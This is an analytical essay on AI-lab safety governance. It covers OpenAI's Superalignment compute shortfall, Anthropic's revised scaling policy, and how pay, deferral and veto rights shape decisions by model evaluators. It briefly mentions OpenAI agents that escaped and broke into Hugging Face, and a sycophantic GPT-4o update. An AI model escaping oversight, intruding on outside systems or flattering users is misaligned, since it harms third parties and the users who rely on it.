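In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and aimed to solve the problem in four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", to be used over those four years.

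OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Teams could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

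The promise was vague enough that OpenAI may not have broken it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. The team lasted about ten and a half months, by which time OpenAI would have owed it about 4.3% of the secured computing power at 5% a year, or about 0.9% at 1% a year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of it.

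Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was moving them to other teams. At least six other safety researchers had also left in the preceding months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that by August, OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

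That summer, U.S. senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour the promise (U.S. Senate, 2024). Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. OpenAI's original announcement partly supports him, since the company expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems and described safety work on current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate. Counting that work towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

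### Why the team went short

A deliberate choice by leaders best explains this case. The researchers wanted the computing power and kept asking for it, so no change to their pay would have helped. Changing the executives' pay might have helped, but nobody has reported which results McGrew's or Murati's bonuses depended on.

Office politics may have contributed. Five of Kahn's sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. Nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said that the problems had existed from the start. If so, the conflict over Altman's dismissal cannot have been the original cause. The dates of the refused requests would show which account is right.

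The shortage of chips is a weaker explanation than it seems, because OpenAI had promised Superalignment a share of the computing power it had already secured, although some of that may still have been on order. A director could compare the team's requests for extra computing power with other teams' requests. If OpenAI had approved 60% of other teams' requests but only one of Superalignment's 12, the chance of Superalignment doing that badly by luck would be about 0.03%. The director would still have to check that Superalignment's requests were no larger than the others.

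OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about how to do safety research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman described an approach that put more weight on testing models in development and less on theory about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI had moved the researchers into its broader research arm "rather than keep them cloistered", though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. If this change of view was why OpenAI refused Superalignment computing power, other safety projects should have received that computing power instead. The leaders gave this explanation only after months of refusals.

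### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment was limited from the start. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a 2026 essay, points out that the policy described its system as "implicitly" requiring a pause, and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

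Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now commits itself to delay in two situations, both involving models that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
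- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not establish that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND says in a report that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

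The last reason explains why Anthropic might one day have had to pause, but not why it should drop its promise to pause, which was made for that situation. Ambiguous tests do not explain dropping it either, because Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

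Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. One critic, replying to the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that in almost every conversation he had had about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who wrote the post and led the work on the new version, accepts that the company is responsible for that impression.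 According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI largely accepts the competition argument and found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. But GovAI warned that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now follow its example.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's leaders made the decision, so different bonuses for its testers would not have changed it. Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for it for about a year.

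The leaders' wealth is harder to rule out as a cause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it, and that every weakening came at a higher valuation. This is weak evidence, because the valuation kept rising, so almost any revision would have come at a higher one, including a revision that added oversight. Version 3.2 in April, for example, let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees, demand outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

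The unanimous vote would be good evidence against wealth as the cause if several directors owned little equity. A reviewer should find out what each of them held. Directors appointed by the trustees became a majority only on April 14, seven weeks after the new policy took effect.

There is some evidence of a sincere change of view. Karnofsky says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The new policy also added duties that someone interested only in speed would have left out, such as regular Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside review. However, reports burden a company far less than a pause would. Memos from early 2025 in which Karnofsky made his case would be stronger evidence, because they would predate the change by a year.

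Competition, at least as Anthropic's leaders saw it, is the best-supported reason for their choice. But a competitor's lead threatens both the company's safety mission and its share price, so leaders would often act the same way whichever of the two they cared about. The two motives would favor different choices if Anthropic had a clear lead and a dangerous model. Waiting would then cost it revenue without letting a careless rival overtake it, and Anthropic says in its new policy that it would wait. Its pause on general releases in November 2026 is at least evidence against the idea that its leaders would never stop once they had dropped the promise.

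### Whether hiring changed Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first while competing commercially.

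Growth can dilute a culture even if the company keeps hiring cautious people. Suppose 80% of the first 200 employees joined mainly because of safety, and 40% of the next 4,800 did. The number of such people rises from 160 to 2,080, but their share of the staff falls from 80% to about 42%. An employee who objects to a rushed test is then less likely to have a manager who agrees.

This explanation does not fit the 2026 policy change, because the people who led it were not recent arrivals from ordinary technology companies. Amodei co-founded Anthropic over concerns about safety at OpenAI, and Karnofsky had written in favour of commitments to stop under set conditions. Nolan's sources spoke nine months after the change and described the company's culture in general. Hiring may matter more for local decisions that thousands of newer employees now influence, such as how long to keep looking for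 a fault. A reviewer could check this by asking early and recent hires in the same jobs how they would handle a test that was running late.

Departures may have had a similar effect at OpenAI. The 2024 resignations did not cause the Superalignment team's compute shortage, which came first, but they left fewer people to defend the next commitment.

### Grading the evidence

A reviewer should grade the evidence for what happened separately from the evidence for why it happened. Documents from the time are usually the best evidence, followed by testimony from named people, whose position and motives readers can check. Anonymous testimony is weaker because readers have to rely on the journalist's judgement. The weakest evidence is inference from an incentive to its likely effect.

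Repeating an anonymous claim does not raise its evidence grade. In an official letter about OpenAI's escaped agents, US senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed employee of the company who had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The quote is still anonymous testimony. Kahn's six sources are better than one, but people who worked with a team of about 25 may all have heard the same story from the same colleague. They had good reason to stay anonymous, since they feared for their jobs or equity.

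Testimony from named witnesses can also be unreliable. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in court that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony dates the news of Superalignment's closure to the end of 2024, but Kahn had reported it in May of that year. Either the witness or the reporter may have merged two events.

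The table below applies the grades to incidents from the checks on pay, release dates, metrics and objectors. It also includes a Fortune (2024) report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. "Personal rewards" includes ratings and standing as well as money.

| Incident | Evidence for what happened | Evidence that personal rewards caused it | Most likely explanation |
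|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff revolt, 2023 | Documents | Inference | Unclear, since money, loyalty and distrust of the board all fit |
| Nine days to test GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous testimony | Inference | Probably a choice by leaders |
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Documents | Documents for the incentive, inference for its effect | Individual rewards, which the company designed |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, 2025 | Documents | Anonymous testimony about usage targets, none about pay | A team's target, with no safety measure to set against it |
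| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Documents | Anonymous testimony | Probably a choice by leaders |
| xAI's "user active seconds" | Anonymous testimony | Inference | A choice by leaders, passed down as a target |
| Weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Anonymous testimony, plus messages that reporters saw | Inference | A choice by leaders to protect a launch date |
| OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, 2026 | Named testimony, with the reasons in dispute | Inference | Unclear |

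In nearly every row, the evidence that individual incentives caused the event is weaker than the evidence that the event happened. Only OpenAI's exit terms stated, in writing, a personal reward for staying silent. Leaders appear in half of the rows, so a reviewer who examined only the pay of ordinary staff would often miss the relevant incentives.

### Why the effect of pay is hard to isolate

None of these cases isolates the effect of pay on a safety decision. To do that, a researcher would need to compare people who faced the same decision under different pay plans, using records of pay and decisions that developers keep confidential.

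Even with the records, a simple comparison could mislead. A developer that cares about safety may pay its testers a flat salary and also give them more time. Comparing it with a less careful developer would then attribute the effects of the extra time to the salary. Comparing one company before and after its IPO has a similar problem, because press attention and legal duties change along with everyone's equity.

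International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that elite researchers are pressing their employers for stronger safety measures despite their huge pay packages. This counts against the simple idea that equity keeps employees quiet. But these researchers can change jobs easily, and their employers often let them speak freely, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of a tester with the same share of her wealth in equity.

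## Changing pay through safety bonuses, deferral and clawback

Nobody has isolated the effect of pay on safety decisions at an AI developer, but a board still has to decide how to pay the people who make them. It can add a reward for safety, delay some pay until the results of a decision are clearer, remove equity from the pay for certain jobs, or reduce the reward for launching. All of these options have drawbacks, and a badly designed safety bonus can give staff a reason to hide problems.

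### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft has published unusually full details of its safety-linked pay, although the scheme covers cybersecurity in general, not dangerous AI abilities. In 2024 a US government review criticised the company for "avoidable errors" that had let hackers in. Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress on security plans and milestones, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance*. From July 2024, security counted for a third of each leader's individual performance evaluation, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024).

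That third is a small share of an executive's total pay, because individual performance determines only part of the cash bonus, which is itself a small part of the total. The table shows what the chief executive, Satya Nadella, would have received for exactly meeting every target in fiscal 2025, which ended that June. The figures come from the proxy statement that Microsoft sent shareholders before its annual meeting.

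| Part of Nadella's pay | Amount at target | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Cash bonus: financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus: security | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement |
| Cash bonus: products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | Directors' judgement |
| Stock: cloud services | $35 million | Revenue growth |
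| Stock: consumer services | $7.5 million | Revenue growth |
| Stock: Xbox content and services | $7.5 million | Revenue growth |

Security accounts for 1.25% of the total, and growth in Xbox revenue counts for ten times as much. Microsoft then adjusts the stock award for shareholder returns, which can raise it by half or cut it by a quarter. The other top executives have a somewhat stronger incentive, because individual performance makes up half of their cash bonuses. If security is a third of that half, it accounts for about $417,000, or 1.8%, of finance chief Amy Hood's $23 million target pay.

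The compensation committee of Microsoft's board judges the executives' security work, and the independent directors make the final decision on Nadella's security work. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that the committee would also consider the opinion of an independent third party that Microsoft did not name.

For fiscal 2025, the directors gave Nadella a security score of 140% out of a possible 200%, which earned him $1.05 million. A score of zero would have cut his pay for the year by about 1%. The directors' published reasons for the score include assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, making progress in six areas of work, and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. These mostly describe effort. An outsider cannot tell from them whether Microsoft had become harder to break into, or what would have earned a score of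 70%.

The directors were generous overall. They awarded the five top executives between 140% and 157% of target for individual performance, while the formula for financial results paid 117%. All five may have had an excellent year, but a score that is always high does little to change behaviour. A reviewer should therefore compare scores over several years and check whether any fell after a security failure.

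Nadella's pay fell by about 6% in fiscal 2026, to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, cites a report that a 5% drop in Xbox content revenue helped reduce Nadella's cash bonus.

The scheme could still have done some good. A chief executive who has to account for security to the board each year may give it more attention, whatever the size of the bonus. Customers also care about security, so the large awards for cloud growth partly reward it. Similar growth awards at an AI developer would not reliably reward good testing of whether its model helps people make weapons, since few customers would notice if the tests were poor. Microsoft also put security into ordinary employees' performance reviews, which may matter more than the executive bonus because those employees make most of the local decisions.

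### What AI pay goals reward in 2026

Few companies link executive pay to AI, and those that do mostly reward using more of it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements that public companies filed in 2026. It found that 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in their executives' incentives, and about seven of those had a separate AI measure. The rest made AI part of a broader goal or considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

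One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance measure in its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption, worth roughly 5%. A few of the 58 did reward some form of caution. One executive's goals included writing guidelines for AI use and managing its risks, and a financial company combined governance milestones with deployment ones. If a single score covers both, though, an executive can make up for weak governance by deploying faster.

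Most of these companies use AI rather than develop advanced models, so their plans are only a rough guide to what a developer would choose. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, is a closer comparison. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, half of the funding for Salesforce's latest performance stock options depends on revenue from two products. The other half depends on "Agentic Work Units", which count the tasks its AI agents complete for customers. A safeguard that made an agent ask a person before a risky step could lower that count, so executives with such an award face the same problem as the product teams that had to raise daily use.

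Noah Kaplan of the pay consultancy FW Cook told the magazine that most companies use AI goals to signal that AI is important, not to reward particular results. A developer could use a small safety goal to signal that safety is important, but staff would compare that signal with everything else the company pays for.

### Why a clean record says little

The obvious safety bonus, paid if nothing goes wrong, fails for rare harms because they usually don't happen even at a careless company.

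Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 4% chance. The careful developer has about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of going five years without an accident, and the careless one has about an 82% chance (0.96⁵). A director who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless should, after five years without an accident, put the chance that it is careful at about 53%. It would take 112 such years for the odds to reach ten to one.

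The bonus is also a weak motive. If a manager receives $10,000 for each year without an accident, halving the risk from 4% to 2% raises her expected bonus by $200. If that reduction cost her $600,000, the bonus would have to be $30 million to make up for the loss.

Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but paying people for a low count gives them a reason not to report. Suppose everyone on a team of 20 gets $10,000 if the year passes without a reported security incident. An engineer who reports one loses $10,000 and costs her colleagues a total of $190,000. If she stays quiet and the incident has a 20% chance of coming to light anyway, her expected bonus is $8,000 instead of nothing. She may also persuade herself that the incident was too minor to count, much as the students in the word-puzzle experiment lied most readily about near misses.

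The harm from rewarding low incident counts goes beyond the money spent on bonuses, because a company learns from reports of small failures that a large one is possible. There were several warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a bonus for a low number of alerts would have given staff another reason to treat each one as unimportant. If reported incidents fall from 40 to 10 after a developer introduces such a bonus, a reviewer should compare the reports with the monitoring system's logs before concluding that safety has improved.

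### Paying for conduct instead

A company can reward staff for what they do to prevent accidents, rather than waiting to see whether accidents happen. It can gather evidence of this work every week, but staff can still meet the company's measures without making anything safer.

| What earns the bonus | How staff could earn it without improving safety | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Few incidents | Leave them unreported or call them minor | Compare reports with logs |
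| Many hazards reported | Report trivial ones, or split one into five | Have another team grade their seriousness |
| Tests completed on time | Choose easy tests, or stop early | Agree on the tests and number of attempts beforehand |
| Results that hold up when others repeat the test | Avoid difficult tests, where a mistake is likelier | Choose the tests and the sample independently |

The words "on time" make the third measure dangerous, because a deadline would put testers under the same pressure as the FDA's drug reviewers. It would be better to require that the tests be complete before anyone approves the release, however long they take.

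Repeating a sample of tests is expensive but informative. Suppose a team runs 100 tests and hurries ten of them. If an independent tester repeats ten at random and can recognise hurried work, the chance of catching at least one of them is about 67%. With a $10,000 bonus at stake, whoever hurried the tests loses an expected $6,700, compared with the $200 that a clean-record bonus offered for halving the risk of an accident. Recognising hurried work is the hard part, so the tester needs the logs and enough time to try methods the first team left out.

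Companies are better off not paying employees for each hazard report. A company that pays $500 per report will receive many, and the people who read them may miss the important one. It can instead make reporting part of the job, thank people for it, and make sure that no bonus falls when the number of reports rises.

### What a $10,000 safety bonus can outweigh

A $10,000 safety bonus is small compared with what the employee with $6 million of equity stood to lose from a delay. A two-month delay would lose her $600,000, so if her objection raised the chance of one by 20 percentage points, her expected loss would be $120,000, or twelve times the bonus.

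But many local decisions involve only days of delay. If the loss builds up evenly over 60 days, each day of delay costs her $10,000, or $2,000 after allowing for her limited influence. A bonus that she would certainly lose by cutting a test short therefore covers about five days of extra testing, or one day for the person who sets the launch date.

A modest conduct bonus may persuade a tester to finish the last few attempts at a task, but it would do almost nothing to make an executive accept a long delay. A board could make the bonus larger, though a $600,000 bonus would strongly tempt the executive to manipulate whatever the board measured.

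### Paying evaluators in cash

The online essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* calls evaluators' equity an "extreme conflict of interest" and says companies could avoid it simply by paying evaluators in cash.

Replacing equity with cash is less simple for evaluators who already own shares. If the employee in the example received cash in place of her $4 million of unvested equity, she would still have $2 million of shares, and the delay would cost her $200,000, so she would have to sell those shares too, on a schedule fixed in advance. The company should also pay the cash as she earns it. If it promised her $250,000 a quarter only for as long as she stayed, resigning would cost her as much as before.

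A large developer could afford to replace its evaluators' equity with cash. At the pay that Anthropic's engineers report, doing so for 50 evaluators would take $12 million to $16 million a year, a tiny fraction of the company's cash. Much of that spending is not an extra cost to shareholders, because issuing shares to staff dilutes their holdings. A startup short of cash would find the change harder, but it could begin with the two or three people whose judgement matters most. It would have to identify them, which would help anyone filling in a decision table.

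Recruitment is a more serious difficulty. An employee who joined OpenAI when it was worth $29 billion did far better with shares than with cash. Good researchers will know this, and some will refuse a job that excludes them from such gains. A researcher on a training team may not want to move to evaluation if it means giving up equity. A company can offer extra cash or contribute to a fund that tracks the whole stock market. It should avoid a fund of AI companies, since an evaluator who owned shares in competitors could profit from a failed test.

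Some people argue that evaluators should hold equity because it makes their warnings more convincing. Colleagues will take an alarm seriously if the person raising it stands to lose $600,000, and they are more likely to trust someone with the same financial stake than an outsider on a separate pay scheme. This argument has some merit, especially at a company where managers can ignore the evaluators. But the expected loss also gives evaluators a reason not to raise an alarm, which makes their silence less reassuring.

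Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. Evaluators with equity raise the alarm only when they are certain, so they catch four of the ten and never raise a false alarm. Evaluators paid in cash catch nine but also stop five safe models.

| Evaluators' pay | Alarms that are correct | Models approved | Approved models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 4 of 4 | 96 | 6 (6.3%) |
| Cash | 9 of 14 | 86 | 1 (1.2%) |

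These numbers are invented. A company that ignored five alarms out of 14 might learn to ignore all of them, which is a reason to agree beforehand on how to respond to each result. The response would then depend on the evidence and not on how much the evaluator has sacrificed. Evaluators paid in cash may also be too cautious, since they lose nothing from a needless delay. Independent checks should therefore cover the models they fail as well as the ones they approve.

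A more radical scheme would pay evaluators little until events proved them right, and then award a huge prize. Only people with savings could take such a job, and they would have a reason to exaggerate. The scheme would also pay them nothing for a warning that worked, because the company would have fixed the fault and no disaster would follow to prove them right.

On balance, cash is the better choice for people whose main job is to judge risk, but it will not make them independent by itself. An evaluator paid in cash still has a manager, wants good reviews and may eat lunch every day with the team whose launch she is delaying.

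### Deferral and clawback

Deferral and clawback are meant to make today's pay depend on what people learn later. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere imposed them on banks after the 2008 financial crisis, because bankers had collected bonuses on deals that lost money years afterwards. Deferral is easier to enforce because the company still holds the money and can cancel the payment, while clawback means recovering money from an employee who may have paid tax on it, spent it or moved abroad.

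The right length of deferral depends on how quickly mistakes come to light. Suppose a manager gets a $100,000 bonus for a release in which she hid a bad test result, and each year there is a 20% chance that somebody discovers it. She also values money 10% less for each year she has to wait.

| Years until payment | Chance of discovery before payment | Value of the bonus to her today, if she is sure to get it | Expected loss from hiding the result |
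|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $90,900 | $18,200 |
| 3 | 49% | $75,100 | $36,700 |
| 5 | 67% | $62,100 | $41,700 |
| 7 | 79% | $51,300 | $40,600 |
| 10 | 89% | $38,600 | $34,400 |

The last column is the chance of discovery multiplied by what the bonus is worth to her today. It rises as the deferral lengthens to five years and then falls, because losing a more distant payment matters too little to her. Deferral also makes the job less attractive to honest managers. To make a bonus deferred for five years worth $100,000 to them today, a company would have to promise about $161,000.

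Deferral is much less effective if the company cancels the bonus only after a disaster. With a 2% chance of disaster each year, the expected loss after five years of deferral is only about $6,000. Deferral works better for banks because bad loans usually appear in the accounts within a few years, while an AI developer could release a badly tested model and never have a catastrophe.

However, a developer can learn about its past tests in other ways, such as reading the logs or testing the old model again a year later with better methods. If the second test finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, a reviewer can check whether the original team used the methods available to it at the time. The team should lose money only if it skipped or hid something, because punishing testers for missing what nobody could have found would drive good people out of the job.

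The rule for cancelling deferred pay matters as much as the length of the deferral. Microsoft can recover executives' pay after misconduct or if it has to correct its accounts. Under a similar rule, a manager who approved an unsafe release carelessly but in good faith might keep all her pay. A rule that cancelled pay after any serious harm would penalize her, but it would also penalize a colleague who had tried to stop the release and give both of them a reason to conceal the harm.

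A company can also use its power to cancel pay as a threat, as OpenAI did in its former exit terms. A vague clawback rule for "misconduct" could frighten employees who raise objections in the same way, particularly when companies and dismissed researchers disagree about what counts as mishandling information. The rule should list specific acts, such as falsifying a result or hiding it from the people approving a release. Independent directors should apply it, and a protected report of a safety concern should never count against anyone.

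### Reducing the reward for launching

Reducing launch rewards is the only one of these schemes that doesn't require somebody to measure or judge safety work. In the multitask model, lowering the tester's launch reward from 1 back to 0.6 would restore all the safety effort she had given up. Raising her safety reward could do the same, but only if the company had a measure of safety effort that it trusted.

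Changing pay this way would cut the employee's launch effort by more than half. A developer that changed everyone's pay would release products more slowly and might lose ambitious staff to competitors. The developer should therefore begin with the people who can shorten a test, refuse an exception or move a launch date. Employees without that power, such as an engineer who designs the payment page, can keep their launch bonuses.

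A company can also keep the launch bonus without penalizing justified delays, by paying the team the same amount if the launch is postponed because of a test result. To stop managers from blaming every delay on safety, the company should require a test result that predates the decision to postpone.

Promotions can undo any of these changes to pay. To check for this, a director can count how many of the last ten promotions to senior product jobs went to people who had delayed a launch.

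### A plan for a launch manager and one for an evaluator

Suppose the launch manager at an AI developer receives $950,000 a year and already owns $2 million of shares. The revised plan keeps total annual pay the same but removes the payment for meeting a launch date.

| Launch manager | Present plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $350,000 | $425,000 |
| Launch bonus | $100,000 if the model is out by the planned date | None |
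| Conduct bonus | None | $25,000 if independent checks find that her team completed the agreed tests before approval |
| Equity | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Deferred cash | None | $100,000 after five years, unless independent directors find that she hid or falsified a result |

The deferred part is in cash because deferred shares would keep her worrying about the share price for another five years. She will value the deferred cash at about $62,000, so the company may have to pay more to keep her, though the higher salary gives her some security.

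Under the present plan, a two-month delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost her the $100,000 bonus and $200,000 on the shares she owns. Under the revised plan, she would lose only the $200,000. That is still a lot of money, so the company should not leave the decision to her alone.

The evaluator needs a different plan, because her work is to find reasons to delay.

| Evaluator | Present plan | Revised plan |
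|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $280,000 in salary and $277,000 in equity | $557,000 in salary, plus a premium if the company cannot recruit without one |
| Shares she already owns | Keeps them | Sells them on a fixed schedule and evaluates no major release until she has finished |
| Bonus | Depends on a team goal tied to the launch | None |
| Performance review | Includes comments from the head of product | Written by a manager outside product, using repeated samples of her tests |
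| If she leaves or the company dismisses her | Loses her unvested equity | Receives six months' salary, with no promise of silence, unless independent directors find that she falsified or hid a result |

The tester's pay no longer depends on whether a model passes, how many tests she finishes or when the model launches. She could still be careless, so somebody has to repeat some of her work. The payment of about $280,000 on leaving makes it easier for her to resign or risk dismissal, but the company may occasionally pay it to someone who did the job badly.

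Neither plan affects the people at the top. No safety bonus a board could plausibly offer would make up for the billions each of Anthropic's founders could lose on paper from a delay.

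## Giving someone the power to stop a release

If pay cannot make founders indifferent to a delay, a board can grant a veto right, which lets a named person or body stop a release or a training run even if the team responsible wants to proceed. The board can choose someone who loses nothing from a delay, but that person also has little reason to approve a release.

### When a delay is worth its cost

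Suppose a 30-day delay costs $300 million and would prevent an accident that did $20 billion of harm. If p is the chance of that accident, the delay prevents expected harm of p × $20 billion, so stopping pays when

p > $300 million / $20 billion = 1.5%

| Chance of the accident | Expected harm the delay prevents | Better decision | Manager judged only on dates | Officer judged only on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
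| 0.5% | $100 million | Release | Releases | Stops |
| 1% | $200 million | Release | Releases | Stops |
| 2% | $400 million | Stop | Releases | Stops |
| 10% | $2 billion | Stop | Releases | Stops |

The manager always chooses to release the model, and the officer always chooses to stop it. Neither decision depends on the chance of an accident, so neither person has any reason to find out what that chance is, and the company might as well not test the model.

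The 1.5% threshold depends on some generous assumptions. It doubles to 3% if the extra month would uncover the fault only half the time, or if customers lose another $300 million by waiting for a useful product. Who pays for the accident matters even more. A developer that expected to pay for only $2 billion of the harm, with the victims bearing the rest, would expect to save money by releasing at any risk below 15%. Its chief executive could weigh the company's own costs correctly and still release at a 10% risk, when the expected harm is nearly seven times the cost of waiting.

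Accidents are too rare for a board to judge the officer by them, and nobody can say for certain which delays were needless. So although penalising a harmful release about 67 times as heavily as a needless month of delay would in principle give her the right threshold, the board would do better to judge her on predictions it can check within weeks. Suppose she often asks for a few more days of testing and each time puts the chance of finding a serious fault at one in five. If 20 such rounds of testing in a row find nothing, she is overestimating the danger, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if her estimates were right.

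### What makes a veto strong or weak

Whoever appoints a veto holder, sets their pay and can transfer them has ways to influence them without overruling them. The power to transfer them is easy to overlook. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who was alarmed when OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its preparedness team. The former employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person there in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but any company can weaken a check by transferring the person who performs it. A veto holder should therefore have a fixed term, and only independent directors should be able to dismiss or transfer them.

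A developer can require an officer's approval for each release, or it can let releases go ahead unless she objects. The difference matters most when she is busy. Suppose she receives 12 requests in a week and has time to read nine. The other three releases wait if they need her approval, but go out unchecked if they don't. A team that needs her approval also has a reason to send complete results early, while a team that only needs her not to object might send 400 pages late on a Friday.

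Somebody usually has to be able to overrule the person who holds the veto, who may be wrong or unreasonable. If the chief executive can overrule it alone, the veto is little more than a strong recommendation. An appeal to independent directors takes longer, but they have less to lose from a delayed release.

The company should also record every decision to overrule the officer. In the example, a chief executive who released the model over the officer's objection would have to write down why the chance of an accident was below 1.5%, or why the estimate of the harm was wrong. Because that document would be embarrassing if the accident happened, lawyers may advise managers to settle such disputes without writing anything down. The software that releases a model should therefore require either the officer's approval or a signed decision to overrule the officer.

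### OpenAI's advisers, directors and stop button

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay but not impose one. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders, so its members work for the people they advise. OpenAI also promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This record would be more useful if the framework also required management to note each time it rejects the group's advice.

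The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. Altman was among its first members in 2024, but that September OpenAI made it an independent committee with the authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The directors on the committee have the advantage of not running the launches, but they depend on management to tell them about a problem in time. A reviewer should ask how many launches the committee has delayed, and whether it heard about the most disputed launches before or after they happened.

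OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs let each of several senior leaders stop a major reinforcement learning run alone. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that before such a run starts or continues, its team must write a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe enough. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team must reply. The leaders who review the result include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

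Giving each reviewer a veto makes a large difference. Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous run and a 5% chance of stopping a safe one. If any one of them can stop a run, the chance of stopping a dangerous run is about 66%, and the chance of stopping a safe one is about 14%.

| Rule for stopping a run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
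|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop it | 66% | 14% |
| Two of the three must agree | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 3% | About 0.01% |

OpenAI's reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because they share an employer and probably all own its equity. If they all deferred to the chief executive, three vetoes would provide little more protection than one. The veto applies to training, so it doesn't establish who can stop a finished model from going on sale. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice.

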